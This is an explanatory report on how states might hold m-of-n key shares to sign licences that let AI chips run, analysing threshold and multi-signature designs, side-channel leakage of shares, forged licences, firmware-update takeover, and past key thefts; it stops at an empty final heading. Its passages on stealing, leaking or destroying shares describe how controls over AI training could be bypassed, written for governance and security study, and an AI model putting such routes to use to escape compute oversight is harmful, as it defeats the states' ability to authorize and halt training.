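# Theft, leakage and refresh of the key shares states would hold to authorize AI training

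## What are the key shares, and what do they authorize?

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, often running for months, and only a few companies can make them. Several researchers have proposed using this bottleneck to control AI training. Manufacturers would build each chip to run large jobs only while it has a valid *licence*, which is a signed message that lets a named chip do a stated amount of computation. A group of states would issue licences together, so that no government or company decides alone. Signing a licence takes secret numbers, and the secret that a state holds towards the joint authorization is its *key share*.

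The arrangement is an *m-of-n rule*, under which any m of the n states that hold shares can authorize training together and fewer cannot. Requiring every state is the special case where m equals n. Under a three-of-five rule, three states can still issue licences if the other two refuse or lose their shares, but two states cannot conspire to issue one on their own. A set of at least m share-holders is a *quorum*. A chip cannot distinguish a state from someone who has copied that state's share, so a thief with m shares also counts as a quorum.

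### Signatures and split secrets

Public-key cryptography lets a chip check a permission without holding any secret. The signer generates a large random number, the private key, and keeps it secret. The signer then computes the public key from the private key. This calculation is easy to do but infeasible to reverse with published methods on existing computers, though that may change during a chip's years of use. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, a check that fails if even one digit of the message is changed.

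To spread one private key over several holders, cryptographers use secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It rests on a fact from school geometry: two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general m points fix a polynomial of degree m − 1. To share a secret s, a dealer takes the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹

with random coefficients, and gives state number i the value f(i). The secret is f(0), the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis.

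In a small example, five states hold shares of the secret 11, and any three can recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The dealer draws the coefficients 3 and 5, so f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x². State 1 gets f(1) = 19, which leaves 2, and States 2 to 5 get 3, 14, 1 and 15. States 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret as 3·2 − 3·3 + 1·14 = 11, where the weights 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which states take part. States 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about the secret, because for each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one curve of this form passes through their two points. Real systems replace 17 with a prime of around 256 bits.

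Used naively, this is a poor way to sign things. Somebody has to put the key back together, and the machine where that happens then holds everything a thief could want. Threshold signatures avoid the reassembly. In the Schnorr family of signatures, to which the common standard Ed25519 belongs, the heart of a signature is the number

z = r + c·s

where s is the private key, r is a fresh random number and c comes from the message and some public values. The formula only adds and multiplies, so the states can split the work. Since s is a weighted sum of the shares, each state i computes rᵢ + c·wᵢ·sᵢ from its own share sᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the sum of these results is a valid z. Nobody has seen s at any point. The states can even create the shares jointly at the outset, which removes the dealer. (Practical protocols add safeguards against participants who cheat.)

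### How a licence starts and stops a chip

James Petrie has published two designs for the licensing step. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the older one, which was intended as a quick fix and needs no new hardware. The firmware, the built-in program that a chip loads when it starts, handles the licensing. Its licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number, and an allowance in clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

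The regulator signs the file and the owner loads it. At start-up, the firmware checks that the chip number matches, that the serial number is higher than any it has already used, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature fits the regulator's public key. If every check passes, the firmware records the serial number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter runs down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

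In the basic version, the chip doesn't send a request. Petrie reserves requests for chips that lack secure memory for old serial numbers. Such a chip would generate a usage request containing random data, and the regulator would sign it. In the basic version, owners can stockpile licences and keep running after the regulator stops issuing them. The protected memory may also have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, which limits how many licences a chip can ever record. Each licence therefore has to allow a lot of use, which delays any shutdown. Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware of this kind could ship within a year, since public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 chip already had the necessary security features. The basic version now matters mainly as the predecessor of more robust designs.

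Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moved the check into the circuitry. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit across the chip, and each one controls some simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100. In this version the random number is the normal route:

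1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is 0 and the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, and the chip passes it out, probably through the owner, to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer, if willing, signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory has fixed in the circuit, and checks that the licence answers its own nonce.
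5. If both checks succeed, the block adds the stated amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation.
6. At 0 the block halts its function again, and the chip's results become useless.

An old licence is useless because its nonce will almost certainly never recur, and nobody can stockpile licences for nonces that do not exist yet. Petrie has chips default to off because there is no reliable way to send a stop signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. The chip stores only a public key, so taking it apart would not help anyone forge a licence. The authorizer holds all the secret keys, so Petrie recommends a quorum of signers there, tamper-resistant key storage, and separate keys for different batches of chips.

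In one estimate, Petrie assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or some 23,000 a second, and every state in the signing quorum would have to contribute to each one. Petrie does not draw the conclusion, but unless the design changes so that one signature covers many blocks, a key share used for licences has to sit in a machine that signs automatically around the clock, not in a safe.

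Such a licence authorizes operations on a piece of hardware but doesn't specify which model the owner will train, or for what purpose. States that want to approve a particular training run have to find out about the run by other means and then decide whether to license the chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) sketch chips that would require a signature on the specific run. That requires a more capable device than a security block, because something on the chip has to identify the run.

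### Two ways to require several states

Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, might sign each licence. The 2025 paper offers multi-signatures as one example of a quorum system. Neither paper works out the cryptography, which could be done in two quite different ways.

In the *multi-signature design*, each state's share is a full private key, and the chip stores n public keys and checks for m separate valid signatures. In the *threshold-signature design*, the chip stores one public key, and m holders of private-key fragments jointly produce one ordinary signature using the kind of arithmetic shown above.

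| | Multi-signature design | Threshold-signature design |
|---|---|---|
| A state's share | a complete private key | a fragment of one joint key |
| The chip stores | n public keys and the number m | one public key |
| A licence reveals | which states signed | only that some quorum signed |
| A state replaces its share | chips must learn a new public key | the holders replace all fragments; chips stay as they are |
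| A state joins or leaves | chips need a new list of signers | the holders redistribute the same key |
| Creating the keys | each state works alone | all states take part in one protocol |

The difference in storage matters least. An elliptic-curve public key takes about 32 bytes, so storing five keys takes little space, even when thousands of blocks each hold a copy. Checking three signatures takes longer than checking one, but the same circuit can check them one after another.

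A chip that counts signatures has to identify each signer, so anyone who later finds the licence can see who signed it. A threshold signature is checked against the joint public key alone and, in the ordinary schemes, looks the same whichever states took part. A chip built for a single authorizer would therefore accept a quorum's signature with no change to its circuits, so states could adopt the threshold design after the chips had left the factory, provided that nobody had ever held the whole key. The security blocks use a standard called ECDSA, whose formula contains a division and is harder to split than Schnorr's, but threshold protocols for it exist too.

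The threshold design looks most attractive when shares need to be changed. Its holders can carry out a *refresh*, which replaces all the fragments but keeps the same joint key, so the chips need no update. With separate keys, a state that suspects a leak has to replace the key itself, which is called a *rotation*, and every chip then needs the new public key. Chips with Petrie's security blocks could not accept one, because their public keys are fixed in the silicon at the factory.

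But threshold signatures bring considerable practical problems. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) describes a working system for robot software whose designers faced the same choice. The system verifies each signature independently, then checks that at least the required number come from listed publishers. The designers knew of FROST, a threshold scheme that produces a single compact signature, but did not use it because it needs interactive key generation and signing, which would have tied all the signers into one running system. They judged that the uses they had seen did not yet justify this burden. The burden would presumably be greater for rival states, which would have to exchange protocol messages thousands of times a second.

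Ordinary signing keys are also easier to support with existing equipment. States would want to keep their shares in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign with a key and never release it. According to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), any commodity module can hold an ordinary signing key, whereas a threshold scheme requires each member to produce a special partial signature that standard firmware does not implement. The same paper mentions a compromise in which one module holds a master key and uses it only after enough approvers have signed. Chips would then receive one ordinary signature, and each state could use ordinary equipment. But the whole key would be in a single device on some state's territory, which the shares are meant to prevent.

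Some cryptographers use "multi-signature" to mean a scheme in which every listed party must sign. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) favors threshold schemes because no single trustee can then block a transaction. A chip that requires only m separate signatures, rather than one from every party, gives the same protection.

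### Who may change the rules

The power to license computation is narrower than the power to decide which computation needs a licence or whose signatures count. In Petrie's firmware design, different parties hold these powers. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip accepts any newer firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can therefore substitute another regulator's key or remove the licence check. Petrie warns that this could happen through theft or through an employee who inserts a back door. Even if a quorum of regulators worked perfectly, whoever controlled that one company's key could bypass it. The security blocks, by contrast, have their public keys fixed at the factory, so nobody can change the list of signers, even for a good reason.

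The flexHEG reports (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would give this higher power to states. In a flexHEG device, a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", a small auxiliary computer that monitors everything going in and out and can block it. Its firmware contains the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for checking a new version. The device first computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It then goes through the attached signatures one at a time, skipping any whose signer is not on the authorized list or has already been counted. It verifies each remaining signature against the signer's public key and, if the signature is valid, adds the signer to a set. The device accepts the update once the set has m members and rejects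 it if the signatures run out first.

This applies the multi-signature design to rules. Petrie and Aarne add that an update may change who can approve later updates and how many of them must approve. They also suggest requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a parameter within a set range. Varying the threshold seems important because, under a flat m-of-n rule, any m holders could use a single update to expel the rest or lower m to one.

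The approvers would likely be major states or groups of states. In the basic arrangement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), all of them must sign any change of rules, so each has a veto. The alternative is an m-of-n vote, in which any m of the n approvers can change the rules. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this, since the others could write rules against a state that lacks the votes to block them. (Blocking takes n − m + 1 votes, not the n − m given in the report.) Unanimity is also risky, because each firmware version would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and a single approver who refused to sign a new one could cause every device to lock down. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version without changing it.

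For licences, they instead suggest that a signature from *any one* of a set of major states could be enough. Shutting off somebody's chips would then require all of those states to agree to withhold their signatures, which guards against abuse, but one stolen share would be enough to license any chip. Petrie and colleagues mention the stricter option of requiring signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments, for the sake of international accountability. Raising m, the number of signatures required, protects better against unauthorized runs but makes it easier to cut owners off, so no value of m protects well against both.

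| Power | Who would sign, in the flexHEG reports |
|---|---|
| License computation | any one of a set of states, or a majority, or all |
| Extend the current rules | some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority |
| Change the rules or the list of signers | all approvers, or m of n |

The powers are separable, but they interact. Each licence can state a minimum firmware version, and a device running anything older stops, so the states that issue licences can force owners to install firmware the approvers have signed. *Long-term keys* are those that chips accept from manufacture and whose holders can certify other keys or change the rules. They would sign perhaps a few times a year, while licences would need thousands of signatures a second, so a state could reasonably store its shares of the two kinds of key quite differently.

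### Where the idea comes from and where it stands

The proposal combines two ideas that appeared within weeks of each other in early 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report on enforcing US export controls from the think tank CNAS, describes operating licences. A security module on the chip would make its operation depend on a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as software stops working when its subscription lapses. In the report's summary, a single party issues the licences.

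The idea of requiring several signers comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes dividing control of the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, using chips that begin work only when all of them have signed the workload. Its precedent is the permissive action link, the lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorized person has taken part. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They noted that shared control would stop a lone actor from taking a reckless step but would also give every party a veto over technical progress. They also noted that the parties would need to know something about a training run to vote on it sensibly, and that the developer may want to hide exactly those details.

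In late 2026 the designs exist on paper and no state holds such a share. The current debate is mostly about stopping AI systems by national order. In July, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reported on a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. In November, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) reviewed the possible switches at each layer of the technology. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) described it as dangerously unclear who would activate the switches. Even a draft treaty as strict as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on inspectors to explicitly approve training runs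 above a monitoring threshold.

The most systematic assessment, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), grades twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Multiparty control of training runs is graded speculative, the lowest grade, and has no prototype. Ansari's open questions begin with how to manage the keys, and also include who would choose the signatories, what happens when one does not answer, and how much delay the signing would add.

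## What can a thief do with some of the shares, or with enough of them?

Under an m-of-n rule, thieves who copy shares one at a time gain little until they have m, and then they can do anything the key allows. But small leaks from many shares can add up even if no share leaks completely, and a thief that is a party to the treaty already has one share.

### Fewer than m shares

In the small example above, two shares left all 17 possible secrets equally likely. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, proved the same for any m − 1 shares. The result holds regardless of the thief's computing power or time, so a spy with two shares of a three-of-five key learns nothing about the key from them. In the multi-signature design, a stolen share can produce valid signatures, but a chip that requires three signatures will reject a licence with two.

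A stolen share still counts toward the quorum, though. If two of the five states want to license a training run and the other three refuse, the two can reach the quorum of three with a share copied from one of the states that refused.

Shamir's guarantee also covers only whole shares. The time a machine takes to sign and the power it draws can depend slightly on the secret inside, and an attacker can measure both. *Improved Bound on the Local Leakage-resilience of Shamir's Secret Sharing* (Maji, Nguyen and colleagues) points out that such side-channel attacks have repeatedly disproved the assumption that a cryptographic device is a black box. Whether a thief can learn something useful by combining a little leakage from every share depends on the arithmetic behind the shares.

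A thief can sometimes recover a whole secret from one bit of each share. This follows from research on data storage. Reed-Solomon codes spread a file over many disks much as Shamir's scheme spreads a secret over shares, with each disk storing one value of a polynomial. If any k values determine the polynomial, the obvious way to replace a failed disk is to read k others in full. *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes* (Guruswami and Wootters, 2015) showed that reading much less can be enough. Suppose 256 disks store one byte each, and any 128 of those bytes determine the polynomial. Reading 128 disks in full takes 1,024 bits, but the paper's method reads only one bit from each of the 255 surviving disks. A shared secret is also a value of the polynomial, f(0), so a thief can treat it as the failed disk and recover it the same way.

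This theorem applies only when there are as many disks as the number system has elements, so it doesn't describe five states with a 256-bit key. But a simpler attack works for any number of states if their arithmetic is also in a field with 2ᵗ elements. Addition in such a field never carries, so the lowest bit of a sum depends only on the lowest bits of its terms. The secret is a weighted sum of m shares, so a spy who learns the lowest bit of each weighted share can add those bits to get the lowest bit of the secret.

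The trick fails for signing keys on the usual elliptic curves, because those keys are numbers modulo a prime. In the small example, the three weighted shares are 6, 8 and 14 (the middle one is −9, which is 8 modulo 17). All three are even, but they add up to 28, and subtracting 17 leaves 11, which is odd. Someone who saw only the lowest bits wouldn't know how many times to subtract 17. A state that backed up its share by splitting it byte by byte, in the field with 256 elements, would lose this protection.

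Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin turned the observation into a theorem in 2018, according to *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Nguyen, 2026). Their spy may ask any one yes-or-no question about each share, such as whether it is a perfect square modulo p. They proved that if p is prime and m is at least 0.907n, the answers have almost the same probabilities whatever the secret is. *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Sun and Wootters, 2026) gives the 2018 figure as 0.92.

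Maji and colleagues have since lowered the required ratio to 0.78, and by 2025 it stood at 0.668. In October 2026 Nguyen and, independently, Sun and Wootters lowered it to just below one half. A month later, *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) lowered it to 0.489. The 2018 paper's conjecture that any fixed positive ratio is enough is still open, though an attack exists when m is only about n/log n.

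A three-of-five rule has a ratio of 0.6, well above the newest bound. But this gives five states almost no assurance, because five is a small n. The theorems hold only when n is large enough, and the remaining leakage shrinks exponentially as n grows.

*Scale, Round, Break* (Boudgoust and Simkin, 2026) describes an attack that also works for small groups. It needs only about log₂ m bits from each share, plus a constant, and a larger prime doesn't stop it. The attack uses the rough size of each share instead of its lowest bit. In the small example, rounding 6, 8 and 14 to the nearest eighth of 17 gives three, four and seven eighths. These add up to fourteen eighths, and dropping a full 17 leaves six eighths, or 12.75. The rounding errors come to at most 3.2, so the secret lies between 10 and 15, which means that three bits from each of the three shares have cut the candidates from 17 to six.

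This matters less for a signing key than it sounds. "Breaking" a scheme in this literature means telling two possible secrets apart, and anyone can already do that with a signing key by checking which one produces the public key. To forge licences, a thief needs the whole key, or enough of it to guess the rest. A few bits from each of five shares leave well over 200 bits of the key unknown.

A thief with two complete shares of a three-of-five key still knows nothing about the key, so for a full recovery, leaks from the other three shares must supply all 256 bits. The same holds for any choice of three, so the five shares must leak at least a third of their length on average, or about 85 bits each. This is a case of a standard storage formula that Guruswami and Wootters cite. That minimum totals about 427 bits, compared with 768 for stealing three whole shares. Thieves could need somewhat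 fewer leaked bits because the public key lets them test guesses.

For a two-of-five key, the minimum a thief needs is a quarter of each share. *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes over Prime Fields via Exponential Sums* (2024) cites repair schemes for a threshold of two that come close to this minimum over large enough prime fields, so the danger extends beyond fields with 2ᵗ elements. For a five-of-five key, the thief needs every share in full.

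The theorems assume that each share leaks a fixed number of bits. Eighty-five bits is a lot to leak in one measurement, but perhaps not over a year of them. A licensing machine that signs thousands of times a second would give a spy beside it a new measurement each time, and could eventually leak its entire share. Partial leaks are less useful against the multi-signature design because its keys are independent, so a thief with a third of each of five keys couldn't combine them into one whole key.

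### A thief who already holds a share

Shamir illustrated his scheme with a company whose cheques need the signatures of three executives. He noted that a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices to forge a cheque. Likewise, a state that already holds one share in a three-of-five arrangement has to steal only two more. In general, if m shares are needed, a member state has to steal m − 1.

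Planners should probably use this smaller number, because the states most able to train a frontier model in secret have large AI industries and many chips, and any workable treaty would have to include them. Under a two-of-five rule, each of these states could license itself after stealing one share. If one signature from any of a set of major states is enough, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for licences, a member could license itself without stealing anything. Allies could also combine their shares, so two members acting together under a three-of-five rule would need to steal only one more.

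Leaks are also more useful to a member, who already holds a share. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker with some complete shares faces the same problem as an outsider attacking a smaller scheme, in which the number of shares needed and the total number are both reduced by the number the attacker holds. For a member with one share, three-of-five becomes two-of-four, and two-of-five becomes one-of-four, where any one of the remaining shares completes the key.

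Negotiators might be tempted to give a major power extra weight by giving it more shares. Shamir described this arrangement for a company that requires three shares to sign. The president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one, so the president can sign alone. If a treaty also required three shares, a state that held two would need to steal only one more, and a spy who broke into that state's vault would get two at once.

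### What a stolen quorum can do

Anyone with m shares can issue unlimited valid licences, which Petrie says would "completely bypass the off-switch mechanism". His security blocks are meant to make physical attacks too laborious to be practical, because an attacker has to disable most of the thousands of blocks on a chip without damaging it, then start again on the next chip. Forged licences work on every block of every chip that trusts the stolen key. If the blocks work as well as Petrie hopes, stealing shares becomes the obvious way to attack the system.

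In the threshold-signature design, m fragments determine the whole curve, so a thief who holds m of them can also calculate the other states' fragments. The thief can then sign on one computer, without the joint signing protocol. Petrie wants his design to protect against the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. At the signing rate he assumes, 10,000 chips need about 230 signatures a second, which an ordinary server can produce.

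The damage depends on what the thief wants and which powers the shares give. This section separates three harms because they require different shares and hurt different people.

Licences exist to prevent secret training, and stolen shares remove only one obstacle to it. The thief must also possess the chips, because each licence has to match a random number from a particular security block, and a large training run needs thousands of chips. The thief also needs electricity, data, skilled staff and a way to hide the operation. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body register chip factories, AI chips and data centers and track chips from production onwards, while national intelligence agencies look for violations. These measures would work equally well against someone with stolen shares.

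Checks for tampering would not catch a chip running on a forged licence, because the chip is exactly as the factory made it. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but a chip with a forged licence would pass. A state might not need a hidden building, either. It could forge licences for chips in a known data center and run the chips for longer than the other states agreed to, so it would have to hide only the extra use.

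The need for thousands of chips also doesn't prevent smaller violations. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on fine-tuning or deployment may take only a few compromised chips, and extracting a powerful model from the protected system may take just one. A thief whose shares also govern firmware might extract the model by signing an update that makes a single device release its stored copy.

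Disabling a rival's chips is harder with licence shares alone, because the security blocks have no off signal and a licence can only add to a chip's allowance. Petrie's older firmware design is more vulnerable to this attack. Its chips accept only licences with a higher serial number than any they have already used. If someone loaded a forged licence with the highest possible number onto a rival's chip, the chip would then reject every genuine licence, unless the firmware limited jumps in serial number.

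Stolen shares that govern updates are far more dangerous, since a flexHEG update can replace the signers. If a thief copies the shares, the states still hold theirs and remain in control of a device until it installs the thief's update. To get that update onto a rival's devices, the thief would need an intrusion or an insider, or perhaps only good timing, if firmware expires every few months and operators are used to installing new versions. A device that has installed the update no longer accepts the old signers' signatures, so they can't sign another update to reverse the change. The thief can then withhold licences from that rival and drop the licence requirement on its own chips. Petrie's security blocks avoid this kind of takeover because their keys are fixed.

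A known theft could undermine trust in past licences even if the thief did nothing more. States would presumably keep licences as a record of who was allowed to use how much computation. But a licence forged with stolen shares looks the same as a genuine one, and its signature doesn't prove when it was made. A state caught with unexplained computation could produce a licence for it, and a state that regretted approving a licence could blame thieves. Even a false rumour of theft might do some of this damage.

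If a threshold key is compromised, every licence signed with it is in doubt. In the multi-signature design, a thief alone can't have produced a licence that includes a signature from a key nobody stole, so the states could keep trusting those licences if they knew which keys were safe.

### Shares that nobody can use

A quorum also fails if too few holders can or will sign. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed all the authorization keys would permanently disable the chips. With shared keys, the attacker would only need to destroy n − m + 1 shares, the same number that can block a vote. Chips with the public keys built into their circuits could then never run again, but the manufacturer might still be able to give a new key to chips that store them in firmware.

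States can achieve the same effect by refusing to sign. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection, so chips everywhere would stop within days of a refusal. Unlike the destruction of a share, a refusal can be reversed, and states can bargain over it.

Backups protect against destruction, and Petrie recommends several encrypted ones in different places. But Shamir had already pointed out that every extra copy of a key is another chance for a break-in, a betrayal or a mistake. Changing m involves a similar trade-off. A thief needs m shares and a saboteur has to destroy n − m + 1, so the two numbers always add up to n + 1, which is six with five states. If m goes up by one, the thief needs one more share but the saboteur has to destroy one fewer.

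| Rule | Shares an outsider must steal to forge licences | Shares a member must steal | Shares whose loss or refusal stops all licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Two-of-five would let any two states license everyone's chips if the other three lost their shares in a war or left the treaty, but also if the other three objected. Five-of-five makes the key very hard to steal, but a fire, a deleted file or a single government withholding its share would stop every chip. Three-of-five strikes the balance Shamir sought with n = 2m − 1. The key survives the destruction of any two shares, and it stays secret even if thieves then copy two of the remaining three.

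An attacker might need fewer break-ins than these numbers of shares, because one flaw could open the shares of several states if they use the same model of security module. Members also have an advantage in sabotage, since a state can withhold its own share. To block authorization, it would then need to destroy only two other shares under a three-of-five scheme, and it wouldn't need to destroy any under five-of-five.

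An attacker can also combine theft with destruction. One who copies m shares and then erases enough originals becomes the only party able to license anybody's chips, and could demand almost anything in return, without touching the update keys. Doing both requires getting into four vaults under two-of-five, three under three-of-five and five under five-of-five. The balanced three-of-five rule is therefore the easiest to exploit this way, unless the states have backups that the attacker can't reach.

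## How have keys held by states and consortia been stolen?

Evidence on how thieves might steal shares of an AI licensing key has to come from other keys. Two well-documented thefts involved secrets that worked on their own, the US Navy's cipher settings and a Microsoft signing key. The other three thefts were of cryptocurrency, which companies have long guarded with m-of-n rules. In all five cases, the secrets or the money went to a foreign government or to hackers linked to one.

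### Secrets that worked on their own

In October 1967 John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to spy for money. He brought a key list with the next month's settings for one of the Navy's cipher machines. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), Walker kept spying until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, his friend Jerry Whitworth, who was still in the service, supplied much of the material.

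Anyone with the right machine and a copy of the list of settings could read the messages. The Navy knew that the Soviets had access to some of the machines. North Korea had captured the most widely used type, the KW-7, aboard the spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, and US forces lost others in Vietnam. But the armed services assumed that the machines were useless without the lists, according to a later U.S. Naval Institute article on the spies of the 1980s. Licensed AI chips would rest on the same assumption. An adversary may own the chip and know exactly how it works, so preventing unauthorized use would depend on keeping the key secret.

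A KGB defector told the FBI that Walker's material had allowed the Soviets to decipher more than a million messages. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, thought they could probably have deciphered far more, although many messages would have been months old by then. Walker claimed that he had mostly sold old key lists, which the Navy guarded less closely. Few commentators seem to believe him, but even old lists could be used to decipher recorded messages. An expired licensing key would be much less useful to a thief, provided that chips rejected new licences signed with it.

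Accounts differ on what failed. Smith, a Navy captain, argued that the official procedures for handling keys would have been adequate if everyone had followed them. Laura Heath, an army major, blamed the design of the system in a thesis whose abstract Schneier (2009) reproduced in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*. Heath found that far too many people had access to the keys, and that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying even in theory. Her explanation fits the facts better. Walker photographed documents, so an auditor who counted the originals would have found none missing. Walker and Whitworth also both served on the same supply ship, and such ships carried several months of key lists at a time.

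The Navy didn't discover the leak itself. From the early 1970s one of its intelligence analysts, Rich Haver, noticed that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't have, but investigators usually blamed careless talk. Smith suggests that the National Security Agency, which was responsible for the ciphers, may have been biased against suspecting them, and that the huge cost of replacing them encouraged people to believe they were safe. In November 1984 Walker's ex-wife went to the FBI. The agent who interviewed her recommended no follow-up, and the report stayed in a file until a supervisor found it during a routine check.

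Regular changes of settings did little to stop the leak, because Walker and Whitworth could copy the new lists too. Smith argues that even if the ciphers had been replaced altogether, the two spies inside the communications service would soon have given the Soviets the new system.

The Microsoft theft is closer to chip licensing because the stolen key signed permissions. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a signed token, and the mail servers admit anyone who presents a valid one. In 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, used a stolen key to sign its own tokens. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body with members from government and industry. The forged tokens gave the group access to the mailboxes of 22 organizations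 and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. Staff changed keys of this kind by hand, and the company stopped changing them after one such change was linked to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams the age of active keys. The Board concluded that the 2016 key would no longer have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued the manual changes, finished automating them, or set up such an alert. States might also be reluctant to change keys, since a botched change could stop licensed chips everywhere.

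The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a second mistake, a flaw in the software that checked signatures, led mail servers to accept it for business and government accounts too. A limit on what a key may authorize therefore works only if the device that checks the signature enforces it.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, 2023, at least a month after it began, through an alert its security team had written. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive subscription. Microsoft disabled the key on June 24, but nine months after the discovery it still couldn't say how or when the key had leaked. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a secret quantum computer. It suspects a connection with a 2021 break-in to its corporate network but has no specific evidence.

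The Board thought that losing a key by unknown means was much more serious than simply losing one, because the victim can't tell whether the same method would still work. States that discovered forged licences might be in the same position. They could replace every share and then lose the new ones in the same way.

### Thefts from a quorum

The cryptocurrency cases test the m-of-n rule itself. Two involve *bridges*, services that let people move money between blockchains. A bridge holds deposits on one chain and pays them out when enough of its appointed signers, called validators, approve a withdrawal.

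The Ronin bridge served an online game, Axie Infinity, and needed signatures from five of its nine validators to approve a withdrawal. On March 23, 2022, thieves withdrew 173,600 units of the currency Ether and 25.5 million digital dollars in two transactions, worth about $620 million according to Fortune (2022). According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the thieves got into the network of the game's developer, Sky Mavis, by deceiving a single employee. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, so this gave the thieves four of the five signatures they needed.

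The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to a separate organization, Axie DAO. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Ronin reported five compromised keys, but by its own account the thieves got the last signature through Sky Mavis's systems, where being able to make Axie DAO's key sign was as useful to them as having the key.

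Nobody noticed the theft for six days, because Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says that the company learned of it when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 Ether and couldn't. It also says that the threshold had been only five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the network, and a higher threshold would have made the bridge more dependent on them.

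Sky Mavis immediately raised the threshold to eight of nine. This made theft harder, but it also meant that any two validators could block a withdrawal, so an operator with four could halt the bridge alone. The company also replaced its own validators and began to recruit more. New validators help only if other organizations run them. If Sky Mavis had doubled its own validators from four to eight while the total rose from nine to 18 and the threshold from five to nine, the thieves would still have needed only one signature from outside the company.

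Three months later, hackers took about $100 million from Harmony's Horizon bridge. Any two of the bridge's five validators could approve a transfer, according to the security firm Halborn, so two stolen keys were enough. ForkLog reported that Harmony's chief executive blamed stolen keys and said the bridge's software was sound. Harmony announced the theft on the day it happened.

According to Ducklin's *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys*, the company stored each key in two parts, but the thieves got both parts of at least two keys. Splitting a key makes theft harder only if someone who gets one part can't easily get the other.

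The FBI blamed the Ronin theft on Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group. It later blamed the same group for the Harmony theft, according to The Record's *FBI: North Korean hacking group Lazarus behind $100 million crypto heist*.

### A quorum that signed the wrong message

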